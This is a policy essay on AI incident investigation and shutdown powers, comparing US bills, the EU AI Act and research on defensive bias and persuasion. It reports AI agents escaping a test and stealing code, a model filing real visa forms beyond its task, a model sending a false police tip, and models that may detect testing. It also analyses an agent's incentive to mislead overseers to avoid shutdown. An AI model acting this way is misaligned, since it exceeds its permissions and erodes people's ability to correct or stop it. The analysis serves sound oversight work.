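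This is a partial separation, because the people who know the model best cannot stop it. But the company being assessed pays the verifier, a closer tie than METR had with OpenAI. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules and an unusual penalty are meant to offset this. A verifier loses its licence if a model it passed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and the developer had failed to carry it out. The verifier can report the weakness and recommend the repair in a supplemental report that corrects an earlier favourable one, so it has a strong reason to admit a mistake early. The secretary and under secretary face no similar rule.

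The bill handles the difference in speed between emergency action and investigation better than H.R. 9917 does. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment exists, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis, last up to 90 days, and be renewable only on a new finding based on the facts at that time. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where secrecy is necessary. Each order would also have to state what would end it, which would have helped Anthropic in June.

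A company would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The secretary would run the hearing or appoint an officer to run it, but would have to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, so a mistaken order could keep a safe system offline for weeks before a judge reviewed it. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

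An order under the Act could precede any harm, because the trigger is a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. An order could also cover a model in development or internal use, so being unreleased would not have exempted OpenAI's research model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July events as a loss of control, but the theft of four code repositories would not by itself have justified an order. The secretary would have had to argue that the agents might do something far worse next.

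In response to the June controls, the Act would also make its own procedure the only way any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent the administration from repeating the approach it took in June, though an official might still claim to be acting on another ground, such as foreign access.

A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluate powerful models for up to 60 days before release. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations but could release a model if the government missed its deadline. The NSA would be an awkward choice to investigate incidents involving a model it had cleared.

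### The European Commission and its scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, both powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to that office without undue delay. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model, using outside experts if the Commission chooses, and lets the Commission request access to source code.

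Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request, where necessary and appropriate, that a provider restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that fails to comply can be fined under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

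The Act also partly separates the two powers. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but Article 90 does not require it to. The panel cannot demand documents itself, although it can ask the Commission to do so. Its relationship to the Commission resembles the CSB's to the EPA, except that Article 90 sets no deadline for a reply.

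An unreleased research model might be hard for the Commission to reach too. Article 2 exempts testing and development from the Act until the model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue at length about whether agents that break out of a closed test have created such conditions.

### Bodies that could only investigate

Two other American bills would copy the NTSB's role as investigator. On 24 September Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI, according to CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026). AI companies now largely investigate their own breaches, which critics cited in SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* see as a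 conflict of interest.

Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. ExecutiveGov describes it as a non-regulatory body with subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings and recommendations. It would look for breakdowns in regulatory oversight as well as technical causes, so it could criticise a regulator that had let a system run. It would also operate a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

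The board's remit, however, is cybersecurity. It would investigate major incidents involving federal civilian systems and other systems, especially those that support critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in might well qualify. An incident in which an AI system gave dangerous medical advice, or caused an accident without breaking into a computer system, probably would not, even if the harm was serious.

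The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to examine major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced it on 18 November, amid a series of tech outages, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that this board would also have no regulatory or enforcement authority and that its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. Unlike the NTSB in aviation, it would need a majority vote to open a case. Published selection criteria and regular congressional oversight would limit its discretion, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

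The ROOT CAUSE board would sit inside CISA, the agency through which the secretary of homeland security would order shutdowns under H.R. 9917. If Congress passed both bills, the investigators would work in the same agency as the officials who had ordered a shutdown or decided against one. The NTSB and the FAA once had a similar arrangement, until Congress separated them. The Homeland Security Department has already housed one investigative panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose record helps show how well such an arrangement protects investigators.

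Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their release. It is not a regulator, so it cannot demand access to a model or order a company to withdraw one. It tests models with the developers' agreement, and a company could stop cooperating.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the executive branch began to build a reporting system without waiting for Congress. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building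 Block of AI Governance*.

The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, days later, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report hacks, breaches and other incidents. Michael's department buys AI and had been in a dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year, so he was not an obviously neutral choice to decide where companies should send their most damaging information.

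The next day the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, compromising the controls that limit its task or keep humans in charge. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Harm to outsiders is not required. If an attacker tricked the agent, the event does not count as a control incident, because the agent did not misbehave on its own.

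These definitions cover the test incidents that H.R. 9917 would exclude, including the visa applications and almost certainly the Hugging Face break-in. Companies that followed the practices would also keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, analyse root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. An outside investigator would then have far better material than OpenAI left METR, but the companies would still investigate themselves and decide for themselves when to restart.

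A reporting system also depends on the company noticing the incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A 72-hour or 15-day deadline would have made little difference, because the deadline usually starts when the company knows something has happened. Hoefer adds that a candid report can help a prosecutor or a plaintiff, which has led to proposals for safe harbours that would limit how others can use such reports against the company.

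### The arrangements in one table

| Arrangement | Receives reports | Can compel evidence | Can order a stop | Hears the appeal | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security, through CISA | The same secretary | The same secretary | The same secretary, then the D.C. appeals court | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary of commerce | Licensed private verifiers have a right of access; Commerce can order extra assessments | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of commerce, then the D.C. district court | Introduced; Trahan is revising it |
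| EU AI Act | AI Office of the European Commission | European Commission | European Commission, by a request backed by fines | The EU's courts | In force |
| Markey's bill | The board, for voluntary near-miss reports | The board | Nobody | No order to appeal | Introduced 24 September |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | The board chooses its cases by majority vote | The board, under access rules in the bill | Nobody | No order to appeal | Introduced 18 November |
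| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody has to report to it | Nobody; testing is by agreement | Nobody | No order to appeal | Operating |
| October 2026 voluntary practices | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Nobody | Nobody | No order to appeal | Published |

All the American bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants H.R. 9917 passed before then. In November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, so he will have more influence over the agenda of the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

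Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As introduced, the Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Her main change is to override only weaker state rules. The new version would also expand incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that she had published a summary but no bill text.

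The choice of arrangement may depend partly on which committee writes the law. Two of the bills came from different parts of the House and relied on different departments. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its chairs. The members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on a response. Like METR at OpenAI, they would depend on what those contacts were willing to tell them.

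## Defensive bias: whether a body with shutdown power would protect its own decisions

*Defensive bias* is the tendency to interpret evidence in a way that protects one's own earlier decisions. Much of the case for separating investigators from enforcers assumes that a combined body would have this bias. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the secretary who ordered a shutdown would be the first to decide whether the order had been a mistake, perhaps only days later. Most people would expect the secretary to be reluctant to admit one.

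### Bias, capture, error and caution

Defensive bias differs from both industry capture and ordinary error. Captured officials serve the companies they oversee, so their mistakes favour those companies. An agency defending its own record can just as easily harm a company, for instance by insisting that a needless shutdown was necessary. Ordinary error comes from thin evidence or poor skill, and better data should reduce it. Better data may not reduce defensive bias, because officials can use it to justify their earlier decisions.

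Defensive bias is hard to tell apart from caution. An official who stops a system that is probably harmless may only be taking the stakes seriously, in which case they would do the same whoever had cleared it. One way to test for bias is therefore to keep the evidence the same, change only who made the earlier decision, and see whether the official's judgement changes.

The formula for shutdowns shows how the bias can push either way. Suppose an official cleared a system in March, so that stopping it in June looks like a confession. Let *a* be the cost of that confession to the official, in the same units as *C* (the cost of a needless shutdown) and *L* (the loss from a missed danger). Stopping now carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C* + *a*, and the official acts only once

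*p* > (*C* + *a*) / (*C* + *L*).

When *C* is 1 and *L* is 9, setting *a* to 2 raises the threshold from one in ten to three in ten, so the official leaves some systems running that should be shut down.

Now suppose the official shut the system down in March and must decide in June whether to let it back. Restarting it is now the embarrassing choice, so the official keeps it off whenever

*p* > (*C* − *a*) / (*C* + *L*).

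If *a* is 0.5, the threshold falls to one in twenty, and a needless shutdown can drag on.

An official who has not yet decided anything may also stop a system too readily, for fear of blame. Missed dangers are much easier to see than needless shutdowns, so the official may add a personal cost *b* to missed dangers alone. The threshold is then *C* / (*C* + *L* + *b*), or one in twenty if *b* is 10. This bias protects a future reputation rather than a past decision, but an agency just criticized for missing a danger will probably feel it strongly. Nobody can measure *a* or *b*, but the algebra shows why outsiders cannot diagnose defensive bias by counting how often an agency orders shutdowns.

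### The argument in four steps

The argument against a combined body runs as follows:

1. People and agencies protect their past decisions.
2. A body that can order shutdowns accumulates many such decisions, including decisions not to act.
3. Its investigators will have to judge those decisions.
4. Their findings will therefore be skewed.

The argument depends on how strong and reliable the tendency in its first step is. Psychologists have studied this tendency for fifty years, mostly in experiments with business students and hypothetical money.

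### Do people protect their past decisions?

In the best-known experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial executive. Some chose which of a company's two divisions would receive research money, while others inherited that choice. The students then learned how the chosen division had done and divided a second sum between the two. They were most inclined to keep funding the chosen division when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly, a pattern Staw called escalating commitment. In AI oversight, the first investment would correspond to clearing a model, the bad results to an incident, and the second investment to letting the model keep running.

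Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Białek and colleagues repeated the experiment with 365 people in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) and found no escalation, since participants put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's online record of replications lists that failure and one mixed result in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, partly supports Staw.

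Using the standard methods of experimental economics, Martens and Orzen (2021) found in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the original investment. On this evidence, personal responsibility probably affects some people's judgement some of the time, but it would be rash to design an agency on the assumption that it always does.

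Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) proposed in *Preference-based escalation* that people persist with their own decisions because they usually like the chosen option better than people who were assigned it. This is simpler than the usual explanation, that they want to justify themselves. In two experiments, participants who had not made the choice but preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as those who had made it. Once the researchers allowed for preference, responsibility had no further effect.

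Replacing the official who cleared a model may help only if the new investigator sees the matter differently. An investigator who trained in the same laboratories and trusts the same tests as that official may defend the clearance just as firmly, even with no reputation at stake. Few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, so this could easily happen in AI.

### What criticism does to the person responsible

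Staw and Ross later advised companies to bring in a different manager when a project ran into trouble. They also recommended reassuring the original manager that the decision had been reasonable at the time, so that stopping would feel less like failure. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested both ideas on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm.

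Each employee read that the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale, had already spent $60,000, and would probably lose the contract to a competitor. They could stop there or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 per cent chance of recovering everything. Stopping was the better bet because it meant a certain loss of $60,000, while continuing meant an expected loss of $80,000. The researchers asked half the employees to assume that they had authorised the spending, and told the rest that a predecessor had. They also varied whether the feedback described the decision as good or poor judgement.

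| | Feedback: good judgement | Feedback: poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the spending | 21 of 31 continued | 9 of 29 continued |
| Inherited it from a predecessor | 11 of 28 continued | 15 of 30 continued |

Half of the people who had supposedly made the decision chose to continue, only slightly more than the 45 per cent of those who had inherited it. Feedback mattered much more, but only to those who felt responsible. Reassurance encouraged them to persist, the opposite of what Staw and Ross had expected, and most of those who read criticism withdrew. Barton and colleagues concluded that a company could do better by keeping the original managers and telling them plainly that things were going badly.

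The experiment challenges the case for separation because it suggests that, under frank criticism, the officials who cleared a model might drop their earlier decision faster than newcomers would. The evidence is thin, however, because the employees only imagined having authorised the money, they all worked for one firm, and each group had about thirty people. A combined body that investigates itself is also poorly placed to supply frank criticism, so the experiment supports having an outside critic more than it supports taking the shutdown power away from the original officials.

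### What happened at the banks

Better evidence comes from decisions banks made with real money. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. A bank sets money aside as a provision when it expects borrowers to default, and writes a loan off when it gives up on it. By doing either, it admits that the lending went wrong. As the researchers predicted, banks were readier to take these steps after their senior managers left. The researchers also tested whether bad loans were driving managers out, and found no sign that provisions or write-offs led to turnover.

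This looks very much like defensive bias in the managers who had stayed, but the new executives' incentives could also explain it. A new executive gains by recognising losses early, because the predecessor takes the blame and later results look better. We can't tell from the turnover figures whether the old managers were too slow to admit bad loans or the new ones too quick. Both biases would matter for AI. An outside investigator who builds a reputation by exposing the regulator's mistakes has a motive much like the new executive's, and may find fault too readily.

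The banks stayed the same and only their leaders changed, so the finding supports separating the person who judges a decision from the person who made it. It does not show that the two must work for different organisations, and separating them within one organisation might be enough.

### Answering for a decision

Officials have to justify themselves to ministers, courts, journalists and legislators, but this may not reduce defensive bias. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability can weaken or strengthen cognitive biases, depending on the circumstances.

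An earlier experiment, *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, found that people who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, tend to shift towards the audience's view. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they think more flexibly and look for flaws in their own reasoning before anyone else can. People who must answer for a position they already hold spend most of their mental effort justifying it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said in Government Executive (2017) that people respond in this last way when they are answerable for something they cannot undo, and that it makes them "more extreme and more rigid."

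A regulator who cleared a model in March and faces a legislative hearing about it in June has a reason to defend the clearance. An investigator who arrives in June with no view on the model, and without knowing what the legislators want to hear, is in the best position to assess it impartially. An investigator who does know may simply tell them what they want to hear, so a separate body needs protection from its audience as well as from the regulator.

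If the official knew in March that outsiders might one day examine the clearance, she would have a reason to look for weaknesses before signing it. Some of the benefit of a separate investigator could therefore come from more careful decisions that the investigator never has to review, though nobody will be able to count them.

Judging officials in a combined body on how they reached a decision, instead of on how it turned out, may be good management, but there is little reason to rely on it as a safeguard. Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that changes of this kind could reduce escalation. But FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and others, who kept as close as possible to the original materials and did not find the original effects. They tested a stronger version of accountability in a second experiment, and FORRT records the replication as a whole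 as failed.

### If AI agents do the reading

An agency that investigates AI incidents would probably use AI agents as well as people. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in gave most of their transcripts to AI agents, and an agency short of staff would be tempted to do the same. AI agents have no careers to protect, so they might seem free of defensive bias.

Barkett, Long and Kröger tested this in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) by running Staw's exercise on o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. Deciding on its own, the model gave a division that had done badly an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million if the model had made the original choice, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had, which is the reverse of Staw's result. When the model instead advised an imaginary vice-president who wanted to put more money into the failing division, it did not support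 the plan in any of 500 trials.

The results changed when Barkett and colleagues had two copies of the model discuss the decision. The pair escalated in 46.2 per cent of trials when one was the boss and the other an adviser, and in 99.2 per cent when they were equals who had to agree. In another version, the model played a finance executive who had championed the failing division for over two decades and whose stock options, job and reputation depended on it. The model put an average of 69 per cent of the money into that division.

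The researchers tested only one model, and more advanced ones have since replaced it, so these percentages may not hold for the agents an agency would use today. The last scenario also combined so many pressures, including a divorce and a child's tuition fees, that it is hard to say which mattered. Still, the experiment suggests that if an agency asked one agent to draft a finding and a second to check it as an equal, the pair could end up more confident in a bad decision than a single agent would have been. The agency should probably also avoid telling the agents which decisions were its own.

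### How many decisions a shutdown body would have to defend

An agency with shutdown power might issue a handful of orders in a decade. It would decide not to act far more often, since every incident report that ends without an order leaves a system running. The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary of commerce more decisions to defend, because each extension of a final order would require a new finding.

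Officials would not be equally committed to all of these decisions. Staw's students knew they were making a choice, as would an official who tested a model for weeks and signed its clearance. An official who let a report sit unread mainly has a lapse to explain. The experiments provide little evidence about lapses, although officials plainly have reasons to hide them.

The strength of this bias therefore depends a good deal on the body's other powers. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA evaluate models before release. The Department of Homeland Security would have fewer decisions to defend under the AI Kill Switch Act, which would not have it approve models before release. Lawmakers who want a combined body could reduce the problem considerably by giving it no part in approving releases. They could also require it to give written reasons whenever it decides not to act. Writing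 reasons down may tie officials more closely to a decision, but it gives a later investigator something to check, so the requirement is probably worth it.

### Who would judge whom

In many investigations, the agency would have no past decision to protect, for example when a new system that it has never examined causes its first incident. The risk of defensive bias lies mainly in repeat incidents, in systems the agency has cleared, and above all in appeals, which under both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would start with the department that issued the order.

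A large agency can have one official review another's decision, but a small agency may not have enough staff to do so. After the cuts at CISA, the same few specialists could end up both making decisions and reviewing them.

A skewed report need not contain anything false, because defensive investigators can choose which questions to ask. OpenAI explained its slow response to the early warnings by writing that the leaders in charge had not seen their significance. That may be a candid account or the kind of justification Tetlock described, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which. The terms of the outside review are better evidence, since they left out the staff's decisions to let the tests continue. A government agency could likewise publish an accurate account of a model's behaviour without ever asking why the agency had let the model run.

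Others could often correct an agency's biased account of its own decisions. A company that objects to a shutdown will have its lawyers attack the agency's reasoning, and a company blamed for an incident will point out that the agency had cleared the model. This check fails when the agency and the company have the same interest. An agency that cleared a model and the company that sells it may both prefer to blame an incident on a careless customer. From the outside this would look like capture, even if no official had done the company a favour. The bias is therefore most worrying when the agency is defending an earlier decision to let a system run, because neither of the best-informed parties wants to expose it.

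### An inspector in March and in June

An inspector at a combined body might clear a new model in March after it stays within its permitted area in all 200 trial runs. In June, a customer's copy of the model sends files to an outside server. Either the model has a dangerous tendency that her tests missed, or the customer set the permissions wrongly and the model did nothing unusual.

A colleague who has never seen the model puts the chance of a dangerous tendency at 30 per cent. The inspector remembers 200 clean runs and puts it at 10 per cent. They then receive logs that are three times as likely if the model is at fault as if the customer is. By Bayes' rule, both should triple their odds, which moves the colleague to 56 per cent and the inspector to 25 per cent.

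The gap between them is not necessarily bias. Clean runs are evidence, and a colleague would be wrong to ignore them. The inspector may well be nearer the truth if the March tests were good. But if they were poor, for example because the model could detect that it was being tested, she has more reason than anyone to know their weaknesses and may be less inclined to look for them.

If her threshold for a shutdown is a one in ten chance of danger, she should stop the model at her estimate of 25 per cent, and her attachment to the March tests does no harm. But if stopping it would also feel like admitting a mistake, her threshold might rise to three in ten, and she would leave it running. The colleague would have stopped it even at that threshold, so the danger is missed only when a favourable view of the evidence combines with a reluctance to admit error. Neither makes much difference when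 the logs clearly show a danger, so defensive bias does harm mainly in doubtful cases.

If a different inspector in the same office takes over in June, she has no mistake of her own to admit, and her threshold should fall back towards one in ten. But she may still trust the office's tests, so she too could start from 10 per cent. If a separate body investigates instead, it might report 56 per cent while the first inspector keeps the power to stop the model. Even if the first inspector only averaged that figure with her own estimate, she would arrive at 41 per cent, above her raised threshold. The separate body would have changed the outcome without the power to order a shutdown, though the model would have kept running while it produced its estimate.

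The example also works in reverse. Suppose the inspector blocked the model in March and the company returns in June with a repair. A fresh reviewer puts the chance of danger at 7 per cent and would release the model. The inspector agrees with that estimate, but she now needs only a 5 per cent chance of danger to keep the model off, so it stays off. The company has every reason to complain, so this mistake is easier to correct than the opposite one.

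### A separate investigator has a record too

A board that can only investigate still has its own findings to defend. Suppose it concludes in January that a badly written instruction caused an incident and recommends a repair, but the repaired system fails in the same way in June. Its January report is now part of the evidence. The board can be just as unwilling to admit a mistake as one with enforcement power, and few people can overrule it. For example, no court may review the Chemical Safety Board's reports. Separating investigation from shutdown power leaves the investigator with fewer decisions to defend, mostly its own past findings, because it does not have to defend the regulator's.

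Separating the two roles doesn't remove the regulator's defensiveness, which returns when the regulator has to answer the investigator's report. An official who reads that her clearance contributed to an incident is again answerable for something she cannot undo, and she may refuse a sound recommendation because accepting it would look like admitting guilt. In a combined body she might have changed course quietly, but a published report makes changing course a public concession. That could make it personally harder for her to do the right thing.

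The research is mixed. In the engineering firm's exercise, 20 of the 29 responsible employees who read criticism withdrew from the failing sale. But the accountability research suggests that people who must answer for a position will defend it more firmly. The results may differ because the employees faced criticism of an imaginary decision and had nobody to convince, while a regulator has a real reputation and a large audience. If so, an investigator might do better to send the regulator its early findings in private, before anyone has taken a public position, and publish them later.

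Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation so that the board could criticise other agencies freely. Given these objections, that is a stronger argument for separation than the claim that it removes bias. When an investigator publishes a recommendation and the regulator must publish its reasons for refusing it, an outsider can read both and judge whether the refusal makes sense. Inside a combined body, the same disagreement might take place between two colleagues in a meeting, and the public would see only the decision. The benefit depends on the regulator having to reply. A defensive European Commission could leave a warning from its scientific panel unanswered, because it has no deadline for replying.

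## Persuasion: whether a body with shutdown power would be easier to talk out of acting

An inspector who has never seen a model has no earlier decision about it to defend, but the company that built it can still convince her to leave it running. Companies facing a shutdown will try to persuade inspectors, and they should be free to, because some of the shutdowns they resist will be mistakes. The important question for the design of an AI regulator is whether a company would find it easier to persuade one body that both investigates incidents and orders shutdowns than two bodies that each do one of these jobs.

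### What counts as persuasion

*Persuasion* means influencing a decision-maker through argument or selected evidence, whether or not the conclusion is true. A company that only informs an official gives her everything relevant to her decision, including information that hurts its own case. It deceives her if it tries to make her believe something it knows is false. A bribe can influence her decision without changing her beliefs.

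The formula for shutdowns makes the distinction more exact. It uses an official's estimates of *p* (the chance of danger), *C* (the cost of a needless shutdown) and *L* (the loss from a missed danger). Good information brings these estimates closer to the truth, and deception deliberately moves at least one of them further from it. Persuasion moves them in the persuader's favour, which may be toward the truth or away from it. A bribe doesn't change the estimates but gives the official a private reason not to act, much like the embarrassment of admitting a mistake.

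A company can therefore persuade an official to leave a model running without arguing about danger. Suppose she puts *C* at 1 and *L* at 9, so that her threshold is 10 per cent, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. The company shows her how many hospitals and payroll systems depend on the model, and she raises *C* to 3. Her threshold is now 25 per cent, so the model stays on. Even if everything the company told her was true, her estimate of *L* may be far too low if it never mentioned what a dangerous model could do to those hospitals.

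### Who would do the persuading

The developer is the most obvious persuader. Its engineers know the system best, and its lawyers know what the regulator has to prove. Officials dropped their demand for a guarantee from Anthropic in June 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether the company informed them that a guarantee was impossible or persuaded them to settle for too little.

A developer can also submit analysis written by an AI model. The aims are still the company's, but the model can produce arguments much faster than a small agency can check them. The company could also influence the agency through the AI tools the agency uses. The outside reviewers at OpenAI, for example, had free use of the company's models. That doesn't mean the models biased their findings, but human readers would find such a bias hard to notice.

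The third possible persuader is the AI system whose shutdown the official is considering. It answers evaluators' questions and writes the reasoning that investigators later read as evidence. If the developer also uses it to draft the company's defence, the official could mistake the system's evidence and the company's defence for two independent sources.

### Why a system might try to influence its judges

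Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches you off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. The agent chooses actions to get the highest expected score. It acts once, its programmers then decide whether to press a shutdown button, and it acts again. It scores points for its task if they don't press the button, and for shutting down properly if they do.

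Suppose the agent expects a score of *v* from running undisturbed and *s* from being shut down. It can take some action, such as misleading its programmers, that costs *k* points and cuts the probability of a shutdown from *q* to *r*. Rearranging the terms in their proof, the action pays whenever

(*q* − *r*)(*v* − *s*) > (1 − *r*)*k*.

If running is worth 100 points and being shut down is worth nothing, an agent facing an even chance of shutdown expects 50 points. Giving up 5 of the points it would earn by running to cut that chance to 40 per cent raises its expected score to 57. This is the better choice even if the agent doesn't fear shutdown or value its own survival.

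Soares and colleagues thought a penalty for deception would only give the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception, so they preferred to remove the incentive to manipulate. If *s* equals *v*, the left side of the inequality is zero and the agent never gains by manipulating people. But if *s* is too high, the agent gains from shutdown, and it might do harm to provoke its programmers into shutting it down. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

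*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the problem in terms of any request to shut down, rather than a button, which suits governments better. In this version, a system should not try to prevent such requests in specified circumstances. A government order would be such a request, and the system would have a reason to influence the officials deciding whether to issue it. The paper also drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, since it might be good for a system about to cause a catastrophe to ask to be shut down.

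These arguments concern idealised agents with a fixed score, and today's language models are not built that way, so the arguments establish a possible motive but not how often real systems act on it. The July break-in is a partial example. If the outside reviewers were right about the agents' motive, OpenAI's agents were preparing an account for the automated scorer that would judge them, but they were trying to pass a test, not avoid a shutdown.

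An attempt to reassure officials is not proof of bad intent either. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might take extra trouble to make sure a program it builds will accept correction, and that this might rightly reassure its programmers. In their model such an action can look exactly like manipulation, because both take effort and make a shutdown less likely.

### One body to win over, or two

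The case against a body that both investigates incidents and orders shutdowns begins with how long its staff spend with the developer. To find out why a system failed, they must work for weeks with the developer's engineers, who will describe each defect as something they can fix. By the time the body decides whether to order a shutdown, its staff know the developer's account better than any other. The developer then has to convince only that body. Staff who disagree can object in a meeting, but if they are overruled, nobody outside has seen the evidence needed to continue the argument.

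Boeing's engineers also work alongside NTSB investigators for months, but the board can't order a shutdown, so Boeing can at most persuade it to write a gentler report.

A separate enforcer has its own weaknesses. Its officials have not read the logs or interviewed the staff, so they must decide from an investigator's report and the developer's reply. An inspector who ran the tests herself may notice when a company's engineer describes them misleadingly, but an official who has read only a summary probably won't. The developer also gets two chances to argue against a shutdown. It can persuade the investigators to soften a finding, in which case the enforcer may never learn what they left out, or, if that fails, it can try to persuade the enforcer.

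Which of these arguments is stronger depends on whose agreement a shutdown requires. There are three possibilities:

- If the enforcer can act only when the investigator recommends it, the company can prevent a stop by persuading either of them. It is then better off than it would be facing a combined body.
- If the enforcer can act alone and the investigator only advises, the company needs to persuade only the enforcer. The investigator's report may make that harder, but cannot produce a stop by itself.
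- If either body can order a stop, the company has to persuade both.

Separating investigation from shutdown power protects against persuasion only if a company must persuade both bodies to prevent a stop. Even then, the protection depends on the two bodies judging independently. If a company has an even chance of persuading each body, it would prevent a stop one time in four when their judgements are unrelated, but up to one time in two if both read the same submission and react the same way.

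Letting either body order a shutdown makes needless shutdowns easier to obtain, because anyone who wants one has to persuade only one body. Rivals, frightened customers and ambitious politicians can also present evidence selectively. Once a system is off, however, the company needs permission to restart it, and two bodies that must both agree are harder to persuade than one.

### How well AI persuades ordinary people

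The answer depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are, which researchers have begun to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with support from Britain's AI Security Institute. The analysis covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

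| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours each on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their scores rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and they remained about four points behind the AI.

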